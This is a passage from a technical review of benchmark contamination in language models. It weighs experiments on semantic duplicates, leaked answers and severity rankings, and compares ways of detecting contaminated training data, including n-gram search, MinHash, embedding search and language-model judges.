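The models in these experiments trained only on duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when duplicates are rare. About 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates were duplicates, and the candidates came from the most similar 0.1% of the data. Multiplying these percentages gives about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training texts for each test item.

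They applied this rate to MuSR. They finetuned each of three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples and, separately, on the same examples with 500 replaced by duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. A further run used exact copies for the 500 replacements. The table gives accuracy after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Items | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
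|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Held-out | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Held-out | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Held-out | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised held-out scores by 9.9 to 11.4 points compared with clean training, a statistically significant difference in all three models. The evidence is weakest for Olmo 3, which showed no held-out gain after five passes. Part of its later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The significance tests compare the models question by question, so they do not account for variation between training runs.

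Training on exact copies of test items gave the Qwen models near-perfect recall of those items, but it helped on held-out items about as much as training on semantic duplicates did. So performance on an unseen item may depend little on whether the training data contain the other test items verbatim or in altered form.

The rate of four duplicates per item comes from a benchmark whose tasks are very common in programming data, whereas no MuSR duplicates were found in Olmo 3's data. Because the experiment duplicates 125 items at once, the duplicates make up 5% of the training set, and the models saw each duplicate ten times. All three models started within about 5 points of 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects, so they had a lot to gain from any practice with the format. The experiment is a reasonable guide to benchmarks with common tasks, but it probably overstates the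 effect on unusual ones such as MuSR.

### Shared source documents

Training data can contain the source document for a benchmark item without containing the item itself. How much this helps a model depends on what the test measures. In the extreme case, the document itself is the test, as in four benchmarks that measure how well a model predicts Wikipedia text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, reports no results on these four or on the Children's Book Test, because the training data contained almost all of their text and the researchers could not find a reliable clean subset.

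For factual questions, the source may state the answer. MMLU asks which meat is in a traditional Reuben sandwich, and the answer is corned beef. One of the reworded test items that Yang and colleagues list is a training text that describes the sandwich and then asks about the meat. An encyclopaedia article that lists the ingredients would be just as useful to the model. But a model is supposed to learn the facts that MMLU tests, and encyclopaedias are where it should learn them. A rule against every text that supplies an answer would prevent it from doing so.

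Reading tests print the source passage next to the question, so a model that has already read the passage gains at most some familiarity with it. This fits the small gain that Jiang and colleagues measured on SQuAD when the training data contained the test texts without their answers.

Documents from one source can also repeat each other. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) examines a benchmark for translating ancient Egyptian texts into German, in which 16 test sentences, or 32%, also occur in the training set. Thirteen of them are stock phrases from medical recipes, such as "Werde getrunken" ("be drunk"), which recur dozens of times in the training data. The genre is so formulaic that splitting the sentences into training and test sets leaves the same phrases in both, even though nobody leaked the test.

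The study estimates the effect by mixing clean and repeated sentences in different proportions and scoring one model's translations of each mix. BLEU was 40.2 with no repeated sentences, 46.5 at the observed 32% and 77.9 with only repeated ones, so the overlap adds an estimated gain of about 6 points. Whether that is inflation depends on what the score is used for. A scholar with another medical papyrus will meet the same stock phrases, so 46.5 may be a fair forecast. The clean score of 40.2 would be a better guide for a letter or a legal text, though it may still be too high.

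### Shared topics

Texts on the same topic are the most distant kind of exposure, and the evidence that they inflate scores is weak. Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts whose embeddings were most similar to each benchmark. On MuSR, accuracy went from 66.0% to 68.6% with texts from the supervised finetuning data and to 65.3% with texts from the reinforcement learning data. On MBPP, it went from 46.4% to 48.8%. None of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%.

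They conclude that similarity of topic alone does not explain the gains from duplicates. This is well supported for the texts they used, but those texts were sometimes not very similar to the benchmark items. The closest matches for MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, out of a maximum of 1, and a manual check found no problems resembling the benchmark's mysteries. Most of the close matches for ZebraLogic were logic puzzles far easier than the test. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with a training set full of detective puzzles of the right difficulty.

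Palavalli and colleagues came closer to that situation in 2024. They divided several benchmarks into equal parts and continued pretraining GPT-2 Large on either the test items or other items from the same benchmark, which they call in-domain data. They then finetuned every model on the ordinary training part. The table shows the summarization results in ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between a model's summary and the reference summary from 0 to 100.

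| Benchmark | Finetuning only | In-domain items first | Test items first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 18.15 | 18.93 | 19.50 |
| SAMSum | 25.83 | 26.39 | 26.98 |
| XSum | 19.80 | 19.99 | 20.08 |

Training on the test items raised scores more than training on in-domain items on all three summarization benchmarks. The difference was about 0.6 points on CNN/Daily Mail and SAMSum, somewhat more than the typical variation between runs, and negligible on XSum. In-domain items alone produced roughly half to two thirds of the test items' gain over finetuning only, so much of the benefit seems to have come from extra practice with the same kind of text. Test items had a clearer advantage in question answering, even when the researchers replaced the correct answers with ones written by GPT-3.5. A short answer is probably easier to recall than a whole summary, which may explain this clearer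 advantage. The experiment used one small, old model and introduced the test items near the end of its pretraining, so their advantage over in-domain items could differ in a modern model.

### Ordinary learning or contamination

Researchers generally agree that reworded test items with their answers count as contamination. Yang and colleagues want them removed from training data, and Palavalli and colleagues count paraphrased test items even though they define contamination more narrowly than most. Researchers disagree about whether different problems that teach the same solution also count.

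The best argument for calling this contamination is that it undermines what people infer from a score. A high score on a murder-mystery benchmark matters mainly as evidence that a model can reason. If training on variants of the mysteries adds 20 points on MuSR and nothing on other detective stories, the score no longer supports that inference, even though the model has become better at MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. Yao and colleagues similarly define contamination as acquiring knowledge of the test data that does not generalize, whatever form the leaked text took.

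Yang and colleagues are less certain about problems that share a structure but use different numbers, and they leave open whether these count as contamination. In one GSM8K test problem, Emil will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he is 24. In a problem from the official training set, Diane will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's when she turns 30. They worry that a model will memorise the solution pattern and fail on anything outside it.

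Palavalli and colleagues take the opposing view that learning a task from material other than the test items is not contamination, since finetuning on an official training set normally improves the test score and nobody objects. Droste and colleagues deliberately included reworded questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks in QA-base, and they point to comparable data in Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. A rule against training on problems with the same structure as test problems would also forbid the training sets of most benchmarks.

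Official training sets can also fail the stricter standard. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 79 test problems in the MATH training set. In one pair, the test problem is how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the training problem is how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

Some people go further and argue that developers should include every common task in the training data, because a model trained on everything its users need would be useful even if it generalised only narrowly. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this aim as legitimate, but reply that developers should then say that the test is no longer separate from the training data, and that wide coverage may still not make a model able to handle something new.

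Held-out items and control benchmarks make part of this dispute testable. Researchers can train a model with and without the suspect material, then compare how its scores change on the original test items, the held-out items and the control benchmarks.

| Seen items | Held-out items | Control benchmark | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | No change | No change | The model recalls particular items |
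| Rise | Rise | No change | The model has learned patterns specific to the benchmark |
| Rise | Rise | Rise | The model has learned a broader skill |

*ConStat* (2024) similarly divides contamination into sample-specific and benchmark-specific kinds, and adds a syntax-specific kind that depends on the wording. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, exact copies of MBPP fit the first row of the table, semantic duplicates of MuSR seem to fit the second, and semantic duplicates of MBPP fit the third. Training on semantic duplicates can therefore produce either narrow or broad learning.

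The second row is only as reliable as the control benchmark. Olmo 3's flat scores on TrueDetective are weak evidence because they were close to chance, and Qwen3 8B did improve modestly on that test after training on MuSR duplicates. ARC-Challenge is a weak control for ZebraLogic because it asks science questions, which a better puzzle solver would have no particular advantage in answering. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend controls that come from the same field and on which the model already scores well above chance.

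A control can also be too similar to the benchmark. HumanEval and MBPP both require short Python functions, so a gain on both might reflect practice with that format rather than better programming ability. Several controls with different degrees of similarity to the benchmark would be more informative than one.

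## Does the damage rise from level to level?

A direct test of the severity claim would expose the same models to each level in turn and compare their scores. Xu and colleagues came closest to this in *DCR*, the 2025 follow-up to their survey. It presents the Data Contamination Risk (DCR) framework, which rates a model's exposure, and reports an experiment with training material for all four levels.

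### How the framework rates a model

A tester can use the framework without access to the training data. The tester writes a "test sheet" of questions about a benchmark (20 per level in the experiment) and judges by hand whether each of the model's responses shows signs of exposure. The examples below are for LIAR2, a benchmark in which a model rates political statements on a six-step scale from "pants-on-fire" to "true".

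| Level | Typical question | Response that counts as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Is or was Trump president of the United States? | One that shows familiarity with the subject |
| Information | How large are LIAR2's training, validation and test sets? | A correct or nearly correct one |
| Data and label | Here is half of a LIAR2 entry. What is the rest? | One that comes close to the real entry |

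The score for a level is the share of its questions that drew a contaminated response. To combine the four scores, the framework uses fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with categories that overlap. A score of 0.70, for example, counts as "high" to a degree of about two thirds. A program then applies five rules:

| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All four scores are low | Negligible |
| The semantic score is medium, or the information score is low | Minor |
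| The scores are medium on average | Moderate |
| The semantic or information score is high | Significant |
| The data or label score is high | Severe |

Several rules can apply at once, each to some degree. The program blends their verdicts into a number between 0 and 1, the DCR factor, and reduces the model's accuracy by that proportion:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − DCR factor)

A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on GSM8K material scored 0.70, 0.13, 0.50 and 0.28 on the four levels, in order from semantic to label. Adjusting for its overall factor of 0.49 lowered its accuracy from 74.2% to 37.8%.

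The rules assume most of the severity order, so the factor cannot serve as evidence for it. When Xu and colleagues changed the data score in this example from 0.50 to 0, the factor fell only from 0.4913 to 0.4907. They regard this as robustness, but it means that failing half of the data-level questions made almost no difference. A low information score also leads to a "minor" verdict, even if the other scores are low too. This probably explains why the smallest non-zero factor in their results is 0.21, which means any model with signs of contamination loses at least a fifth of its score.

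### The injection experiment

The unadjusted scores are better evidence. Xu and colleagues continued the pretraining of nine open models: two InstructLM models, whose original training data are public, and seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each benchmark and level, they mixed ordinary web text with at most 15% benchmark-related text and trained the models on the mixture for three passes. The table shows the unadjusted accuracy and uses the paper's column names.

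| Model and benchmark | Baseline | Semantic | Information | Data | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLM-1.3B, SST-2 | 29.2% | 39.2% | 41.1% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| InstructLM-1.3B, GSM8K | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LIAR2 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 29.8% | 32.2% | 45.7% |
| Average of all nine, SST-2 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 80.6% | 93.6% | 95.4% |
| Average of all nine, LIAR2 | 21.7% | 28.0% | 29.9% | 31.8% | 40.4% |
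| Average of all nine, GSM8K | 40.6% | 41.4% | 42.1% | 51.8% | 52.4% |

On all three benchmarks, the average score rises with every level, but the models' training data makes this weaker support for the severity claim than it seems.

### What the training texts contained

According to the paper's appendix, the data-level text was each benchmark's official training set and the label-level text was its test set, both with answers. No model in the experiment trained on test questions without their answers, so the experiment does not test the data level. The big jump in the data-level column shows the effect of training on thousands of solved practice examples.

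The semantic column has a similar gap. Its texts were general material about the task and included no deliberately reworded test items, which are the most harmful kind of semantic exposure.

The last two columns are still comparable, because both involve solved items from the same benchmark. Test items raised the average score by 0.6 points more than training items did on GSM8K, 1.7 more on SST-2 and 8.6 more on LIAR2. Most of the LIAR2 difference came from the models with at least 7 billion parameters, which scored 13 to 19 points higher after training on the test set than after training on the training set.

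On GSM8K, four of the five smallest models did better after training on the training set than after training on the test set. Xu and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly from the greater variety of the 7,473 training problems, while large ones can memorise the 1,319 test problems. This is plausible, but some of the gaps are only one or two points and could be chance. Because the two sets differ in size, it is also hard to separate the effect of seeing the test from the effect of the number of examples.

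InstructLM-1.3B started at 29.2% on SST-2, although the test has only two possible answers and guessing would give about 50%. The scoring program looks for a label in a fixed position, and the model probably often failed to write one there. Some of the rise to 94.6% must therefore come from learning to reply with "positive" or "negative". Measuring this part would have required a run on solved examples from a different sentiment benchmark.

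The gain also depended heavily on how much room a model had to improve. Training on the SST-2 test set with its answers raised InstructLM-1.3B's score by 66 points but Qwen2.5-72B's by only 2.5, because the larger model already scored 95.8%.

Another comparison suggests that the gains from the official training sets came mostly from practice. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed versions of Llama 2 that had been finetuned on known material. They measured how much finetuning increased each version's advantage on the original test questions over paraphrases of them. Training on the test set increased this advantage by 18.7 points, while training on the official training set changed it by −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, only two models had trained on the official set, and the measure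 excludes any improvement that helps equally with both wordings.

### Problems with the adjusted scores

Xu and colleagues designed the framework to be easy to understand and to need little computing power, which developers have little reason to devote to detection methods that do not improve their models. They also warn that adjusted accuracy takes the risk of contamination into account but is not the score a model would get with all contamination removed.

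Even so, the adjusted scores are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.6% on SST-2 without any injected material, and its factor of 0.68 reduced this to about 31%. A model that had learned nothing about sentiment would be expected to score 50% by guessing, yet Xu and colleagues interpret the 31% as showing that Qwen2.5-7B does poorly on truly new examples.

They report that the adjustment brings scores to within 4 points of the uncontaminated baseline on average, but they compare each adjusted score with the *adjusted* baseline. After training on the SST-2 test set, Qwen2.5-7B had an adjusted score of 30.9%, which counts as an error of only 0.2 points because the adjusted baseline was 30.7%. This comparison shows that the adjustment is consistent but doesn't show whether it is correct.

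The correction looks less successful when compared with the unadjusted baselines. After training on the GSM8K test set, the nine models scored an average of 11.8 points above their baselines. Their adjusted scores were 15.7 points away from those baselines, so the correction made the estimate worse. However, earlier exposure may have inflated the Qwen baselines themselves, and nobody can rule that out without the training data. The correction did help for the InstructLM models, which started with a factor of 0. It lowered InstructLM-1.3B's contaminated GSM8K score from 12.1% to 8.9%, closer to the original 4.9%.

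The factor may also partly measure ability. Its correlation with accuracy ranges from 0.66 to 0.92, depending on the benchmark, and Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the factor reflects inflated performance. But a more capable model knows more about the world, and knowing who has been president counts as contamination on the test sheet. On GSM8K, the factor before any injection rose from 0.21 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.66 for the largest. Larger models also memorise more, so both explanations may be partly right.

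On LIAR2, the factor failed to detect a large, known leak. Training on the test set raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 21 points, but its factor fell only slightly, from 0.570 to 0.565. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier exposure was already so high that further exposure made little difference, but this is hard to reconcile with such a large gain in accuracy.

They also acknowledge that they did not test any model above 72 billion parameters, that only the two InstructLM models had public training data, and that a single stage of injection may not resemble the repeated exposure in a real training pipeline. They add that the framework does not yet work for tasks such as translation and summarization.

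### Damage to an exposed item

Other experiments compare some of the levels more cleanly. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev finetuned two small models on half of GSM8K, with answers, in either the original or a reworded form. They measured how much better each model did on the exposed half than on the other. The lighter training was a single pass, with the test items mixed into ordinary instruction data.

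| Model and training | Gap after original wording | Gap after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, default | 79.4 points | 50.4 points |
| Llama 2 7B, lighter | 50.7 points | 20.7 points |
| Phi-2, default | 36.0 points | 20.0 points |
| Phi-2, lighter | 12.1 points | 6.3 points |

The original wording did more damage than the reworded version in every case, which agrees with the survey's order. But the reworded items, which the survey places at its mildest level, still gave an advantage of 6 to 50 points. Exposure to test text without answers usually raised scores much less in the translation and reading experiments, except when reinforcement learning could generate the missing labels. Those experiments used different models, tasks and training stages, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a reworded question with its answer often does more damage than the original question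 without its answer, which is the reverse of the survey's ranking.

The damage is usually worse when a model has seen the answer as well as the question. Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models, and most scored higher on items that appeared online with their answers than on items that appeared without answers or not at all. This is only a correlation, and questions with published answers may also be easier.

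The effect of a leak also depends on its format. When Palavalli and colleagues turned open questions from the reading benchmark SQuAD into multiple-choice questions before leaking them to GPT-2 Large, the leak helped less than one in the original format. For the Children's Book Test, which is itself multiple-choice, leaking the items without the wrong options helped more than most of the other versions they tried. The answer was present in both cases, so these leaks belong to the same level even though their effects differ noticeably.

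### Damage to the whole score

Even a correct ranking of the damage per item would not say which kind of exposure distorts a benchmark score most, because that also depends on how many items are affected. If each item counts once, at its highest level, and exposure helps only with exposed items, the total is

total inflation = sum over levels of (share of items exposed × average gain per exposed item)

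Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items leaked with their answers, raising accuracy on those items by 60 points. The leak adds 0.05 × 60 = 3 points to the overall score. Suppose another 76% of the items have semantic duplicates in the training data, raising accuracy on those items by 10 points. The duplicates add 0.76 × 10 = 7.6 points, more than twice as much, although the damage per item is only a sixth as large.

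These numbers are illustrative. The 76% comes from CodeForces and the 10 points from the finetuning experiments on MuSR. Nobody has measured the gain on CodeForces itself. Still, in this example, an average gain of 4 points would be enough for the duplicates to outweigh the leaked answers.

The information level is unusual because a fact such as "most of the answers are C" can affect every item. The share in the formula is then 100%, so even a small average gain raises the total score by the same amount.

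The gain per exposed item is also limited by how well the model would do without the leak. A model that would answer 95% of the exposed items correctly anyway can gain at most 5 points on them. Leaked answers therefore do the most damage to benchmarks on which models still get many items wrong.

When exposure also helps with unexposed items, the gain on the whole benchmark includes their share multiplied by their gain. Spiesberger and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on both halves, so their results allow this calculation. In the table, the gain on the whole benchmark is the average of the gains on the two halves. The MuSR figures compare each model with a version finetuned on clean data.

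| Benchmark and model | Exposed half, exact copies | Exposed half, semantic duplicates | Whole benchmark, exact copies | Whole benchmark, semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Olmo 3 7B | 16.6 points | 8.7 points | 9.5 points | 8.0 points |
| MuSR, Olmo 3 7B | 23.0 points | 16.9 points | 11.6 points | 14.2 points |
| MuSR, Qwen3 8B | 38.8 points | 13.2 points | 22.7 points | 11.6 points |
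| MuSR, Qwen3.5 9B | 37.7 points | 15.3 points | 24.7 points | 13.4 points |

Exact copies did more damage than semantic duplicates to the exposed items in all four cases. Across the whole benchmark, they remained about twice as harmful in the Qwen models, but the difference nearly disappeared on MBPP and reversed for Olmo 3 on MuSR. The reversal may be due to chance. In practice, semantic duplicates probably affect a larger share of items than exact copies do, which would increase their overall effect relative to that of exact copies.

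A larger gain is not always worse, though. Part of the gain from semantic duplicates on MBPP, for example, may be real programming skill. *ConStat* treats a gain as more serious the more narrowly it applies. In its ranking, the worst kind disappears when the question is reworded, and the least serious extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. By this standard, memorised answers are the most serious problem even when they add few points to the total, because they are no evidence of how the model would do on other questions.

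### Estimates from real training data

For models that are already trained, researchers can estimate the product of share and gain without knowing either exactly. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define the estimated performance gain as a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items with no sign of exposure. If *s* is the share of exposed items, and the model's accuracy is *A*ₑ on those and *A*_c on the clean ones, then

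estimated gain = [*s* · *A*ₑ + (1 − *s*) · *A*_c] − *A*_c = *s* · (*A*ₑ − *A*_c)

The difference in score between exposed and unexposed items equals the inflation if the two groups would have been equally hard without the exposure. If the exposed items are easier anyway, perhaps because they concern well-known facts, this estimate is too high.

Singh and colleagues searched the training data of the first Llama models for text from 13 benchmarks. They estimated that contamination raised the largest model's scores by 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These figures may be too high, because for each model and benchmark they chose the definition of a match that showed the strongest effect.

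A large share of matching items does not always raise the score much. On two other benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, up to about half of the items had matches, but Singh and colleagues found no measurable effect. Meta used their approach for a later generation of models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 52% of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, was contaminated with virtually no effect on the score. A match of a few words may reveal nothing about the answer, or the model may have learned the fact from many other texts.

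A smaller share of exposed questions can distort a score more than a larger share. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of exposure for 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions and estimated gains of 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject category. The share reached 66.7% in philosophy, but the sample averaged only nine questions per subject, so that figure could mean six out of nine.

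### Damage to a ranking

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and score inflation that affects all models equally does not change their order. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, once using the original questions and once using paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Both the paraphrases and a separate set of newly written questions indicated that a model had an unusual advantage in only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark.

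The method can detect a serious leak. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking and then scored them on paraphrases, one that had trained on the test set fell 10 places, and another, trained with a higher learning rate, fell 17. In a simulation that gave half of the models an advantage on half of the items, the correlation dropped below 0.97 only when the advantage reached about 16 points.

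The public models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. Testing with paraphrases also doesn't reveal which models trained on reworded items, although the ranking based on newly written questions was similar, with a correlation of 0.972. Because the method compares models with one another, it cannot detect inflation that they all share. If every model has seen the complete answers, the ranking can therefore stay the same, but a much weaker advantage held by only one of two closely matched models can change their order.

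### The version of the claim that survives

The claim that damage rises from level to level holds up best for a single test item when only one factor changes. If the wording, number of copies and training stage stay the same, a leaked question usually does more damage with its answer than without it. When the answer is included, the original wording usually does more damage than a paraphrase.

These two comparisons do not justify a ranking of all four levels. They do not show whether a reworded question with its answer does more damage than the original question alone, though the evidence suggests that it often does. They also do not cover the information level, whose effect no experiment has isolated. The effect on the overall score depends on the amount of exposure as well as its level, since a few leaked answers can raise the score less than a large number of weaker hints.

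## Searching the training data: why looser matches are harder to find

The survey also claims that contamination becomes harder to detect towards the semantic level. A developer who has the training data can search it for benchmark items, but the difficulty depends on what the search accepts as a match. A strict rule misses altered items, while a loose one also flags harmless texts. Four versions of the baker's problem illustrate this.

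| Version | Training text |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | "A baker sells 12 rolls at 3 coins each. How many coins does the baker earn?" |
| New price | "A baker sells 12 rolls at 4 coins each. How many coins does the baker earn?" |
| Reworded | "Twelve rolls went for 3 coins apiece. What did the bakery take in?" |
| German translation | "Ein Bäcker verkauft 12 Brötchen zu je 3 Münzen. Wie viele Münzen verdient er?" |

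### Shared word sequences

Most developers search for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. A program typically converts the text to lowercase, removes punctuation, cuts every benchmark item into n-grams and stores them in an index. It then looks up the n-grams of each training document and flags the documents that match.

The baker's problem has 16 words and therefore nine 8-grams. The version with a new price keeps the last nine words, which contain two of those 8-grams, so a search for a single shared 8-gram finds it. A search for 13-grams misses it because every run of 13 words includes the price. The reworded version shares at most two consecutive words with the original ("3 coins"), and the German version shares only the numbers, so an n-gram search would find neither at any practical value of *n*.

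There is no standard rule for how much overlap counts as contamination. As Li and colleagues summarise, OpenAI counted a single shared 13-gram for GPT-3 and a shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4. For PaLM, Google required 70% of an item's 8-grams to appear in the training data. Li and colleagues used a more tolerant measure in their own web search. It allows small insertions and different word forms but penalises changes in word order.

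N-gram searches also produce false alarms. Yang and colleagues give the example of two MMLU questions about different theorems in group theory, which match just because both have the answer options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". *K2-Horizon* reduces this problem by giving rare n-grams more weight than common ones. Its procedure starts from one shared 8-gram, extends the match token by token, and requires short items to match more closely than long ones. The developers used this procedure to search all their training data for items from 208 benchmarks.

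These searches cannot match a benchmark item to its translation, so it can help to search documents before translating them. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus made by translating web documents into 36 languages. The developers searched the source documents for benchmark items before translating them.

### Choosing a rule by its effect on scores

Singh and colleagues judge a rule by the estimated gain described earlier rather than choosing one by convention. By this standard, a good rule flags items that seem to have given a model an advantage.

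They compared four rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Each rule gives an item a score between 0 and 1 according to how much of it matches the training data. Three of the rules add up all the matches, while the fourth, called longest-match, counts only the longest one. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues then chose the score above which an item counts as contaminated by maximising

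*z* = estimated gain / (σ / √*N*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the benchmark and *N* is the number of unflagged items. This favours cut-offs that leave enough clean items for a reliable comparison.

The longest-match rule detected a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other rules. It was the only rule to detect a significant gain on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. Phrases such as "to make every square inch of the" occur in many unrelated documents, so a rule that adds up all the matches can flag a problem as leaked when only such phrases match.

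Stricter settings mostly missed real cases. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of the items shared an 8-gram with the training data of the largest Llama model, but only 33.8% shared a 10-gram. The items that only the 8-gram search found also contributed to the estimated gain. Ignoring n-grams that occurred only a few times in the training data also made the search worse. Allowing up to five mismatched tokens made almost no difference, because it hardly changed which items looked most contaminated.

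This approach gives developers a reason to prefer one rule over another, but it can favor the wrong one. A rule that happens to flag easy items will also show a large gain. If a leaked item did not help the model, the method treats the match as a false alarm even though the text was in the training data. The method also needs a trained model, so developers can use it to improve the next search but not to clean the data for a first model.

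### Overlap between whole documents

MinHash is a fast way to find documents that are nearly the same. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in both together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

A hash function assigns a number to every n-gram, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions and counts how often the smallest numbers match, so it can estimate the similarity without comparing the full texts.

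The original baker's problem and the new-price version each contain 14 three-word sequences and share 11 of them. Their similarity is 11/17, or 0.65, which is below a typical threshold of 0.8. MinHash can even miss an exact copy. If a web page with 1,000 different three-word sequences includes the whole baker's problem, the similarity is only 14/1,000. MinHash is therefore better at removing duplicate web pages than at finding a short test question inside a long page.

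### Soft pattern matching

A soft search looks for words in the same order as in the test item but accepts words with similar meanings. The program described by Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, represents each word as a list of numbers, so that related words have similar lists. It compares a phrase from the test with a phrase from the corpus using the formula

similarity = 1 − log_β[1 + Σ(β^(1−*cᵢ*) − 1)]

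where *cᵢ* is the similarity of the two words in position *i*, and β is 10,000. The result stays close to that of the worst-matching pair of words. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, "medal" and "medals" have 0.85, and the two phrases together have 0.62. An extension of the formula allows inserted and missing words, with a smaller penalty for words such as "the".

Trying every combination of similar words would take too long. The program starts with words similar to the first word of the phrase, drops those that never occur in the corpus, and extends the remaining phrases one step at a time. It usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, although the index takes up 21.6 terabytes.

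Yoneda and colleagues searched this corpus for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 10-token phrases and flagged it if at least 80% of the phrases had a match with a similarity of at least 0.6. An exact search flagged 338 questions, and this soft search added 36. On manual inspection, 29 of the 36 were real matches. Of these, 18 had small changes such as an extra comma, and 11 had different numbers. One MATH problem gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11. The corpus contained the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution.

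The soft search added few items, perhaps because altered copies are rare in this corpus, or because the search cannot recognise most alterations. It compares word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" and would usually miss copies with a new sentence structure. It found copies with slightly different wording, which is much easier than finding every semantic duplicate.

### Embedding search

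Embedding search represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and flags pairs of texts whose lists have a cosine similarity above a threshold. Unlike the earlier methods, it can recognise a reworded test item that shares no phrases with the original.

The threshold is difficult to choose. Yang and colleagues found that abstract algebra questions resemble one another much more than sociology questions do. A threshold of 0.8 might work for algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds no theoretically best balance between missed items and false alarms for any current method.

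Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often a high similarity indicates a duplicate. Among the candidate pairs that their language-model judge assessed, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore miss the many duplicates with lower similarities, and 15% to 40% of the pairs above it would not be duplicates.

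Computing time is another obstacle. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors to embed their text, which included only 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data. Embedding the full data would take roughly 100 times as long on the same processors.

### Language-model judges

A language model can check whether a training text and a test item are the same problem. Checking every pair would take far too much computation, so Yang and colleagues first used embedding search to select the training texts most similar to each item. GPT-4 then labeled each selected pair "True" or "False".

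They tested several methods on questions from three MMLU subjects. Each test used 100 random pairs and 100 pairs made up of a question and its copy, rewording or Chinese translation. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the subjects. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pairs that are real matches, with recall, the share of real matches that the method flags. It is 1 if both are perfect and 0 if the method finds no real matches.

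| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0.82–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.98–1 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.94–1 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 | 1 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

Yang and colleagues deliberately reworded the questions in ways that an n-gram search would miss, so the zeros on these questions do not measure how well such a search works on ordinary paraphrases. The judge's results are more informative, but random pairs are easy to reject, and half of all the pairs were real matches, which would never be true of a training corpus.

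Developers have begun to use judges in practice. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search of post-training data for items from 30 benchmarks. The developers used two simple similarity measures to select candidates and a judge to identify those severe enough to remove. They tested the judge on artificially contaminated texts with changes ranging from typing errors to paraphrases and translations. Its reported catch rates were 87.5% and 79.1%, and it wrongly flagged only one harmless text.

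The next table applies all these methods to the baker's problem. The n-gram and MinHash results follow from the wording, while the others are predictions based on the experiments.

| Method | Exact copy | New price | Reworded | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 8-gram | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Shared 13-gram | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| MinHash, threshold 0.8 | Found if the page contains little else | Missed | Missed | Missed |
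| Soft pattern matching | Found | Probably found | Probably missed | Probably missed |
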